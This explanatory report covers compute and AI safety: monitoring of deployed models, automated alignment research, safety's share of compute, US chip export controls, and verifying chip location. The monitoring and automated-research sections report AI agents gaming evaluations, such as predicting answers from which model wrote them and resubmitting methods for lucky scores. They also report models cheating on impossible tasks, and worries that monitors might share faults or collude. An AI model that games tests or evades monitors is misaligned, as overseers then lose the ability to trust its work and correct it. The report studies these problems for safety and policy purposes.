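Safety researchers inside the companies have also run short of compute. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than humans, and it grew to about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune, reported that a lack of compute had stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who co-led the team and resigned in May 2024, wrote that it was sometimes "struggling for compute".

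Some safety research could use almost any number of chips. In 2024 Anthropic researchers tried to identify the concepts that their model Claude 3 Sonnet represents internally. They thought that finding all of them with their method would take much more compute than was used to train the model. But theorists trying to work out what a safe AI system would look like need hardly any chips. Few safety experiments, if any, have approached the scale of a frontier training run.

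*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, an online forecast, rates ten areas of AI research from 1 to 10, with higher scores for areas that a shortage of compute holds back less. The five safety areas average about 8 and the five capability areas about 4.5. Alignment theory gets a 10, while improving the first and largest stage of training gets about 2. The ratings are only an informed guess, based on the author's judgement after a week's work and the opinions of three chatbots.

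If the ratings are right, doubling the supply of chips would speed up capability research more than safety research. But the ratings may understate what safety researchers could do with more chips. Researchers who can't get many chips choose questions that don't require many, so their work appears to need few.

### Monitoring models in use

Developers monitor their models by running other AI systems that check what the models do. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this takes extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, or about one more chip for every five running a model, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work.

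OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August, in the same weeks it paused some of its training. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which need more computing power and search the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff, who should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

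OpenAI requires the monitoring system only when models at or above the level of one called Sol use tools during reinforcement learning or testing, and when its newer Astra models use tools at all. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents for inference. Monitoring all of that inference at the same rate would have taken about 170,000 more, which exceeds the company's whole fleet two years earlier. Ordinary conversations may take less compute to monitor than agents, but a company short of chips has a reason to monitor less.

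More chips only help monitoring keep up with the models being monitored. If a company doubles its chips and uses the new ones as it used the old, it has twice as many monitors watching twice as many models, but the same number of people to investigate alarms.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review only about 50 of them. At half an hour per transcript, reviewing them all would take 1,250 people working full time. Anthropic doesn't need people to read every transcript, because AI systems filter and summarise the flags first. But people have to trust that filter, and they would rely on it more if Anthropic ran more agents.

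How well this works depends on whether AI systems will report on one another honestly. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is fairly optimistic. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he argues that models show little sign of scheming or colluding, and he calls the resulting ability to use models as monitors perhaps the best news so far in AI safety. Pistillo and colleagues are more worried, because standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to misbehave. If a monitor has the same hidden fault as the model it watches, running more copies of it won't help.

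### AI systems that do safety research

Extra chips would help safety much more if companies could use them to run AIs that do safety research. Two sets of experiments at Anthropic suggest that companies already can, at least for problems with a clear measure of success.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, start from the view that people, not chips, are the bottleneck in alignment research, because there are many more promising ideas than researchers to test them. They gave nine Claude agents a problem that resembles humans supervising an AI smarter than themselves: how to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. The score is

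(trained model's result − weak model's result) ÷ (best possible result − weak model's result),

where the best possible result is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the best possible result is 80%, a method that reaches 70% scores 0.5. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

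The agents succeeded with small models, but when the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that they applied it badly. The agents also looked for shortcuts. In a programming test, they worked out which AI model had written each solution and which models were usually right, so they could predict the answers without solving the problem.

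In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the more practical task of correcting ten known faults in small models, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single H200, and submitted the model to a separate evaluator. The evaluator took the geometric mean of several tests of the same fault, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on just one. For example, closing 90% of the gap to a perfect score on one test and 10% on another earns 0.3, while a simple average would give 0.5.

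The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which experienced human researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the agents, because the 28 humans had up to eight hours each and no chance to revise, while the agents could choose the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and Anthropic paid the humans $150.

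This research needed very few chips. At half an hour each, 150 training runs take 75 hours, or about three days on one chip. Even MIRI's draft treaty would allow experiments of that size. But a company needs large numbers of chips to train a model like Claude and run many copies of it as agents.

Anthropic also tried the approach on one of its own large models, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Within 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, they had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Anthropic's usual training has to prevent many other faults too, and nobody tested whether the agents' improvements would survive further reinforcement learning.

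In both studies, people still had to decide what to measure. Wen and colleagues now think designing good tests is the main bottleneck. Chen and colleagues found that agents working towards only one test produced methods that didn't generalise, and that 2.4% of runs involved cheating, such as resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Another thousand chips would let agents try more methods against the existing tests, but some faults are too rare or too new to have a test.

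### Problems without a reliable score

Capability researchers can usually tell whether an idea has worked. They train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Safety researchers can't release a potentially dangerous model just to see whether it does harm. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real danger, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They think people often make such judgements badly. AI agents trained to win human approval could learn to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

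More experiments could make people more confident without making them more likely to be right if the experiments share a flaw. Suppose ten tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten pass it is one in ten billion. If the same AI system designed all ten and they share one flaw, the chance could be as high as 10%, and a thousand more tests with that flaw wouldn't reduce it. Real tests fall somewhere between these extremes, but it is hard to tell where.

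Bowkis and colleagues don't claim that automated research has already led to such a disaster, but they cite evidence that current models produce misleading work, especially when a task is hard. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time.

Poor feedback is also the main reason *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that AI will make most kinds of capability research ten times faster before it does the same for safety. A commenter disagreed because an AI system that can do week-long tasks may take a week to test. Capability researchers will therefore wait longer for results as models improve, while many safety experiments will still take minutes or hours. If that's right, cheap AI labour could help safety more than capability, particularly when chips are scarce.

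Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of six to 12 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that progress depends on building institutions able to do automated research well, and that alignment research will not automatically speed up as AI becomes more capable.

Anthropic's experiments give this argument some support. Before the agents could start, people had to choose and check the tests, hide some of the data from the agents, and set up monitors to catch cheating. But the same system then worked on ten different faults, so this kind of preparation can be reused many times. The paper's argument is stronger against a plan to buy chips and begin safety research at the last moment than against automated safety research in general.

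### Whether alignment improves with scale

Chips could also help safety if models behaved better as they became more capable. Barak thinks this has happened to some extent, since models have become more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. But he doesn't think alignment has improved fast enough to match the higher stakes. Models still sometimes lie, obey cleverly disguised harmful requests, and earn rewards without doing what their developers wanted. His four graphs are deliberately "fake" and illustrate his impressions rather than plot data.

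A model can become more reliable while the danger grows. If its rate of serious mistakes halves in a year, but people give it four times as much work in which a mistake could be serious, the number of serious mistakes doubles.

Barak wants researchers to find ways to use more compute to improve honesty, monitoring and the behaviour of large groups of agents. He expects this to take several rounds of experiments, and he expects AI to help but not to solve the problem alone. In his view, safety work could use many more chips, but researchers first need better methods for using them.

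Anthropic's results show how much the method of alignment training matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though the test was quite different from the training. Training them on cases similar to the test improved their scores on it, but not their behaviour in separate audits. A company that chose the second method could spend heavily on alignment training and gain little.

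In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". This is compatible with the May results, which concern a few successful methods. Neither source shows how much doubling the compute for alignment training would improve a model's behavior.

### How much developers give to safety

When OpenAI launched the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over the next four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips, and one source said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

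Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised computing power would soon have become a small part of its total, because the promise covered only a share of the chips OpenAI had in 2023. A fifth of the computing power it had at the end of that year would have been 1.2% of its total at the end of 2025. That percentage would have been higher if the promise included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

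The best figure for 2026 is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of AI research compute in the week of 13–20 July, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes measures that would let the public follow AI development inside companies. That week may not be typical, since one large training run could change the share considerably.

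Six per cent of a large total is still many chips. If Anthropic used about half its compute for research and development, as OpenAI did, 6% of that half would have been about 36,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Staff numbers are harder to determine. Olson (2026), in the newspaper opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Olson calls the estimate of the companies' staffing rough. Any count also depends on whether it includes people whose work serves several purposes, such as engineers who secure a company's computers or train its models to follow instructions.

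Publications are easier to count but are a weaker measure of effort. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had an AI model decide from each title whether the work was about safety. The share of safety work was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

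The fall at Anthropic may not be real. A commenter pointed out that many of the company's safety articles appear only on a separate website, which the count left out. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of research in other sciences, which lowers the share of its work that counts as safety. The biggest problem is that companies rarely publish work that makes their best models more capable, so a count of publications can't show how they divide their effort.

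Safety's share of compute is a better measure, but a low share doesn't prove that a company neglects safety, since much safety work needs few chips. Refused requests for compute are stronger evidence, because they show that researchers had a use for chips they didn't get. Kahn found such refusals at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. There is less direct evidence of such a shortage now. When OpenAI moved its Astra work to more secure systems in August 2026, it gave safety and alignment work priority.

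### Changing the share instead of the supply

People who say that safety work doesn't benefit from more chips may mean either that safety researchers can't use them or that developers don't provide them. If safety researchers can't use more chips, most new chips will speed up capability work, which is a reason to limit supply. If developers choose not to give safety researchers more chips, governments could require a larger share for safety without limiting supply.

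The difference is easy to see with Anthropic's 6%. Take 100 units of research compute and, for simplicity, count everything outside safety as capability work:

| Research compute | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units, 6% for safety | 6 | 94 |
| Supply doubles, same share | 12 | 188 |
| Same supply, share doubles | 12 | 88 |
| Supply halves, same share | 3 | 47 |
| Supply halves, share doubles | 6 | 44 |

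Doubling safety researchers' share of compute gives them as much compute as doubling the whole supply. It reduces the compute for capability research by only about 6%, which is about three weeks of growth if compute triples every year.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a way for outsiders to check how a company allocates its compute. The company would log every computing job, including who ran it and on which chips. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into capability work and other uses, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to verify. Dean and Larsen think basic checks would be too easy to cheat, but stronger ones could keep the error to about 6%. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and customers get 51%.

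The hardest part is deciding what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more profitable, so a company could relabel commercial work as safety work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape the limit. That makes cheating harder, but it could discourage companies from doing useful safety research that also improves their products.

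Nobody knows what share of compute should go to safety. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) suggests 25% once models score 205 on Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure is based partly on nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs, but that is weak evidence of how many chips AI safety researchers could put to good use.

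Safety research could also take chips from customers instead of from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two options in an economic model. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, giving safety research some of the customers' compute, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%. When the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Under the rules Gan tested, cutting capability research as well lowers either result by less than one additional percentage point. But the model assumes that more compute produces useful safety knowledge, which is the point in doubt.

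A required share and a limit on supply can also work together. As the last row of the table shows, a company that lost half its chips could keep its safety compute unchanged by raising safety's share from 6% to 12%. Safety researchers' need for chips is therefore a weak objection to limiting the largest companies, if the limit comes with a rule on allocation. University researchers would need separate protection, because they have no large fleet of chips to reallocate.

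## The laws on who may buy or rent AI chips

No government requires developers to reserve a share of their chips for safety work. American export controls restrict which foreign companies may buy or rent advanced chips. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions, wherever their chips came from. None of these laws limits how many chips an American company may buy.

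A law can affect the gap between AI capability and AI safety by slowing capability everywhere, by shifting capability from one country to another, or by making developers do more safety work. Export controls mostly shift capability between countries.

### How an export control works

The US Commerce Department decides which AI chips need a licence before anyone sends them abroad. Its main measure is a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

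1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. That limit is just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100, which has a TPP of 4,992.

Some slower chips also need a licence because of their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Without this test, buyers could get round the limit by linking many small, efficient chips.

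The rules also depend on the destination, and are strictest for countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. They extend to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in those countries, so a seller needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, just as it would to supply the parent. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but American law still applies because it covers foreign goods made with American technology.

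When a seller applies for a licence, the department either starts by presuming it will refuse or considers the case on its merits. Anyone who deliberately sells without a licence faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The department can also fine a company up to twice the value of the sale, or cut it off from American exports. Losing access to these exports could ruin a data-centre company that needs new chips every year.

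### American chip policy since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. At first the rule covered only fast chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had connection speeds of 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 calculated as fast as an H100, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

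The administration closed this loophole in October 2023. It dropped the connection speed test, added the performance density test, and extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries so that buyers there couldn't resell the chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under one of the new limits. The Trump administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and three months later agreed to grant them.

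The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to the whole world. Most countries in its middle tier could each have imported up to 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, with extra allowances for small orders and approved data-centre companies. In a rare attempt to control models as well as chips, the rule would also have required a licence to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful closed models.

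The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it wouldn't enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions protests from industry and US allies. The rule remained on the books until November 2026, which left companies unsure whether parts of it still applied.

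The Diffusion Rule would have done little to slow frontier AI development, because it put no cap on the United States or its closest partners. OpenAI alone had about 35 times a middle-tier country's basic allowance at the end of 2025. The caps also would not have kept dangerous training runs out of the middle tier, because the basic allowance of about 50,000 H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed, can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The rule would mainly have concentrated data centres in the United States and a few allied countries.

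President Trump then loosened the controls on China. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 there, and AMD its MI325X, if the US government received 25%, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000, the department stopped presuming that it would refuse and began to consider each application case by case. The limit is just high enough for the MI325X:

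| Chip | TPP | Licence for China under the January rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | Presumed refusal |

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its 25% charge as an import tariff. The chips come from Taiwan and have to enter the United States for testing before they go on to China. The tariff makes the chips more expensive but doesn't pay for any safety work.

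Little computing power reached China under the rule because the country bought few H200s before Nvidia stopped shipping them in November. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced chip could legally rent the same chip in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to an official opinion of January 2009 that export rules didn't cover supplying computing power over the internet. The government confirmed that view in 2014, when few people expected rented computers to matter much to national security.

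The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, still regulates the chips more than their rental. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. A data centre that starts renting to such companies after its chips arrive also needs a licence. Data centres that were already renting to them have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

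Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, these chips would take more than five years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule should therefore stop Chinese companies from training the largest models on rented chips without American permission. But the companies could still do useful work below the threshold. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which 758 chips could supply in five months.

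The threshold applies to each data centre, or to a group of them linked closely enough to work as one. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected owners. It would struggle to train one large model across the separate sites, but it could easily run copies of a finished model at each one. The rule is likely to hold back Chinese training more than Chinese inference.

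The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, because they don't pose the same threat to national security. But a customer could quickly switch the same chips to training a language model, so the exemption works only if the data centre's owner knows what its customers are using them for.

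Chip exporters and data centres have to investigate their customers and anyone who owns those customers, even indirectly. This is the closest the United States has come to making foreign cloud companies check who uses advanced chips. The checks cover a customer's nationality and owners but not how carefully it tests its models, so a developer based in India would pass even if it were reckless, while a careful one based in China could be refused.

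The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Microsoft can therefore get chips for a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Countries that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their own exports to the United States.

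Chinese companies might also rent chips inside the United States. The rule applies to data centres overseas, and moving chips within the country isn't an export. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a separate rule that would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help hackers.

Parts of the November rule may not survive a legal challenge. Morrison Foerster describes some of the government's claims about earlier rentals to Chinese companies as contestable. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January. If the rule holds up, some of the capacity that Chinese companies give up will go to other customers. The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably while giving American ones slightly more computing power.

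### The chip bills in Congress

Congress may soon write several of these controls into law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes two versions of the annual defence bill, one passed by the full House and the other by a Senate committee. On 8 December a senior House Republican released a new text that includes three measures on chips. The House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). It would also need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

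The best-known measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence.

The Commerce Department's default is already to refuse licences for Blackwell chips, so the ban would have little immediate effect on what China can buy. It would mainly stop the president from reversing that policy. Trump suggested in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened Blackwell, and his decision on the H200 showed how quickly the policy can change. If the bill became law this month, the ban could run out in mid-2028, when Blackwell chips will no longer be the newest.

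The bill would also require the Commerce Department to have a licence rule for remote access. This would make it harder for a later administration to return to the 2009 view that renting isn't an export, and it could strengthen the legal basis for the November rule. The Chip Security Act, another of the three measures, would require companies to track chips they ship abroad.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching the measures to it gives them a good chance of passing, though not a guarantee. Faisal notes that Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied last year to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the bill.

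Even if all three measures pass, they will do more to protect the American lead in AI than to slow frontier development, and they won't lead American developers to do more safety work.

### Controls on chipmaking machines

China could make up for lost imports by producing more chips itself, but it needs machines that only a few foreign companies make. The October 2022 rules covered American machines and barred Americans from helping China's most advanced factories, but American companies don't make every important machine. If the Dutch and Japanese governments hadn't imposed similar restrictions, Chinese factories could have bought many of the tools they needed from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and American toolmakers would have lost sales for little benefit.

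The Dutch government has kept ASML from sending EUV machines to China since 2019. In 2023, under American pressure, Japan began to require export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands began to require them for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. These machines use older technology than EUV, but a factory can print quite fine circuits with them by exposing each wafer several times. China could still buy simpler models, and ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

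The third measure in the defence bill, the MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones. It would put pressure on the Netherlands and Japan through the American technology inside their machines. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the act. The act would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today.

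An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The current version would require the company to get American permission. These machines need regular repairs and spare parts, so limiting service can reduce what Chinese factories produce with equipment they already own.

A Chinese company can also design its own chip and pay a foreign factory to make it. Foreign factories must already presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless there is good evidence that it isn't. The November rule leaves chip designers in restricted countries with fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

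Of all the export controls, those on chipmaking machines have the best chance of slowing AI worldwide, because they can reduce the total number of AI chips made. Nvidia can sell the chips barred from China to other buyers, but a factory that China can't equip makes no chips at all. ASML can sell some of the machines elsewhere, but other buyers may use them to make chips for cars or phones. The effect is small at present, because Chinese factories make only a few per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia supplies, but it would grow if China could have caught up without the controls.

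### Laws that give developers safety duties

Other laws use thresholds of training compute to decide which developers have to take safety precautions:

| Law | Training compute | Revenue test for the main duties | Deadline to report a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
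| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million a year | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million a year | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

The European law presumes that a model above its threshold poses a "systemic risk", meaning it could do harm on a very large scale. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, then reduce the risks it finds and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous enough for these rules to apply, and the European Commission can apply them to a smaller model that is. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict the sale of their models in the EU.

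California's law, in force since January 2026, mainly requires transparency. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not punish employees who report dangers. The law lets developers decide most of the plan's content and doesn't give the state power to block a model. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements.

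A developer has to meet these duties whether it owns its chips, rents them or smuggled them in. The EU's law also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, so a laboratory in Beijing has to comply if it wants European customers.

The thresholds miss some capable models, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold but below the American ones. Export controls may make this problem worse, since a company short of chips has a strong reason to find methods that need less compute.

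The American fines are also small. A million dollars would have bought 32 H100s in 2025, and the largest developers have the equivalent of more than a million H100s. They may worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits. A European fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, which is enough to influence its plans.

These laws add safety duties but barely slow capability progress. In the earlier formula for the gap, they can raise the rate of safety progress without changing the growth of compute. How much they raise it depends on what developers do beyond publishing documents and reporting accidents. SB 53's one provision on chip supply sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers access to more chips.

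An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required American companies to report any cluster rated above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 50,000 H100s, and any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. It didn't limit the size of either, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Governments could also use chip licences to impose safety duties, as Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would. Licences for the H200 already set conditions on the number of chips sold, the supply left for American customers, and the buyer's checks on who uses the chips. The US government could also require buyers to test any large model trained on the chips. It would then have to check that they complied, and a Chinese company might buy slower Huawei chips to avoid having American inspectors in its data centre.

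## Controls built into chips and checks on their use

Export controls work only if the government can find out where a chip goes after the sale and what people do with it. Smugglers can forge paper records, and inspectors can visit only a few data centres. Some engineers therefore want to build checks into the chips. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or attached to a chip that reports, proves or limits how people use the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 ways of monitoring or controlling computing power by how close they are to being ready for use. Many of those that would help most to enforce a treaty are also the least ready.

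### Checking where a chip is

Some AI chips, including the H100, contain a secret key for signing messages. To check a chip's location, a landmark server, which is a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server times the exchange. The signature shows which chip replied, and the owner can't prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time.

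Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had on average 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is at most

300 km per millisecond × 5 milliseconds = 1,500 km

from the server. Light in a glass fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 km. Cables also take detours and routers add delay, so in practice the chip is usually nearer still. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away.

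A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one, because the owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A chip that takes 100 milliseconds to reply could be in China, or nearby with a bad connection. Timing replies to several servers helps locate it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. GPS is far more precise, but its signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and anyone can fake them with about $200 of equipment.

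The server's operator can locate a chip more precisely than the speed of light allows only by assuming a normal network speed. If signals usually take twice as long as they would through a straight fibre, the operator might conclude that a 10-millisecond reply came from within 500 km. But an owner with a private, direct cable could have sent it from 1,000 km away. An owner who extracted the chip's key could also put a copy in a decoy near the server and run the real chip anywhere.

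A location check also can't show who is using a chip. An H100 in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that chips in a ship or a warehouse can't reply to a check at all. It proposes running location checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

Inspectors can be fooled too. According to a 2026 US indictment, people linked to the server maker Super Micro shipped servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest switching equipment on during inspections, or asking owners at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips.

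Location verification is the closest to wide use of the mechanisms built into chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says that Nvidia would only have to update the chips' firmware, the software that controls the hardware, and that fewer than 500 landmark servers could cover the world. IAPS estimated that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published by a Georgetown University research centre in September 2026, is more cautious. It predicts that location checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that supporters have given too little attention to the shortcomings.

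The American chip industry's trade association called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing, but its later actions make his account plausible. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold. Google already tracks its own AI chips for security, two people familiar with its operations told Reuters.

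### Measuring how much a chip does

Cloud companies record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. These records, combined with data on power use and network traffic, can reveal AI training. Ansari cites software that recognised training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Customers can also hide a large job by splitting it among several cloud companies. In theory, someone could have hidden the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

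These records don't cover companies that own their chips, but a meter on each chip would. The H100 already counts its operations, though the counters are meant for finding faults and aren't secure against an owner who wants to change the readings. A trustworthy meter would have to sign its readings and resist tampering.

If the meters in a data centre of 10,000 H100s recorded 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month and the owner could account for only 1.5 × 10²⁵, an inspector would ask about the missing 5 × 10²⁴, which is more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. But the meters count operations in safety and capability experiments the same way, so regulators couldn't use them to enforce a rule that reserves a share of compute for safety unless someone also checked what each job was for.

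### Proving what a job did

Confidential computing is one way to check a job. The chip runs a program in a sealed-off area and signs a statement of which program it ran. A regulator could use this to confirm that a developer had run an agreed safety test, without seeing the model. According to Ansari, existing versions for AI chips worked on only one chip at a time, while a frontier training run uses thousands.

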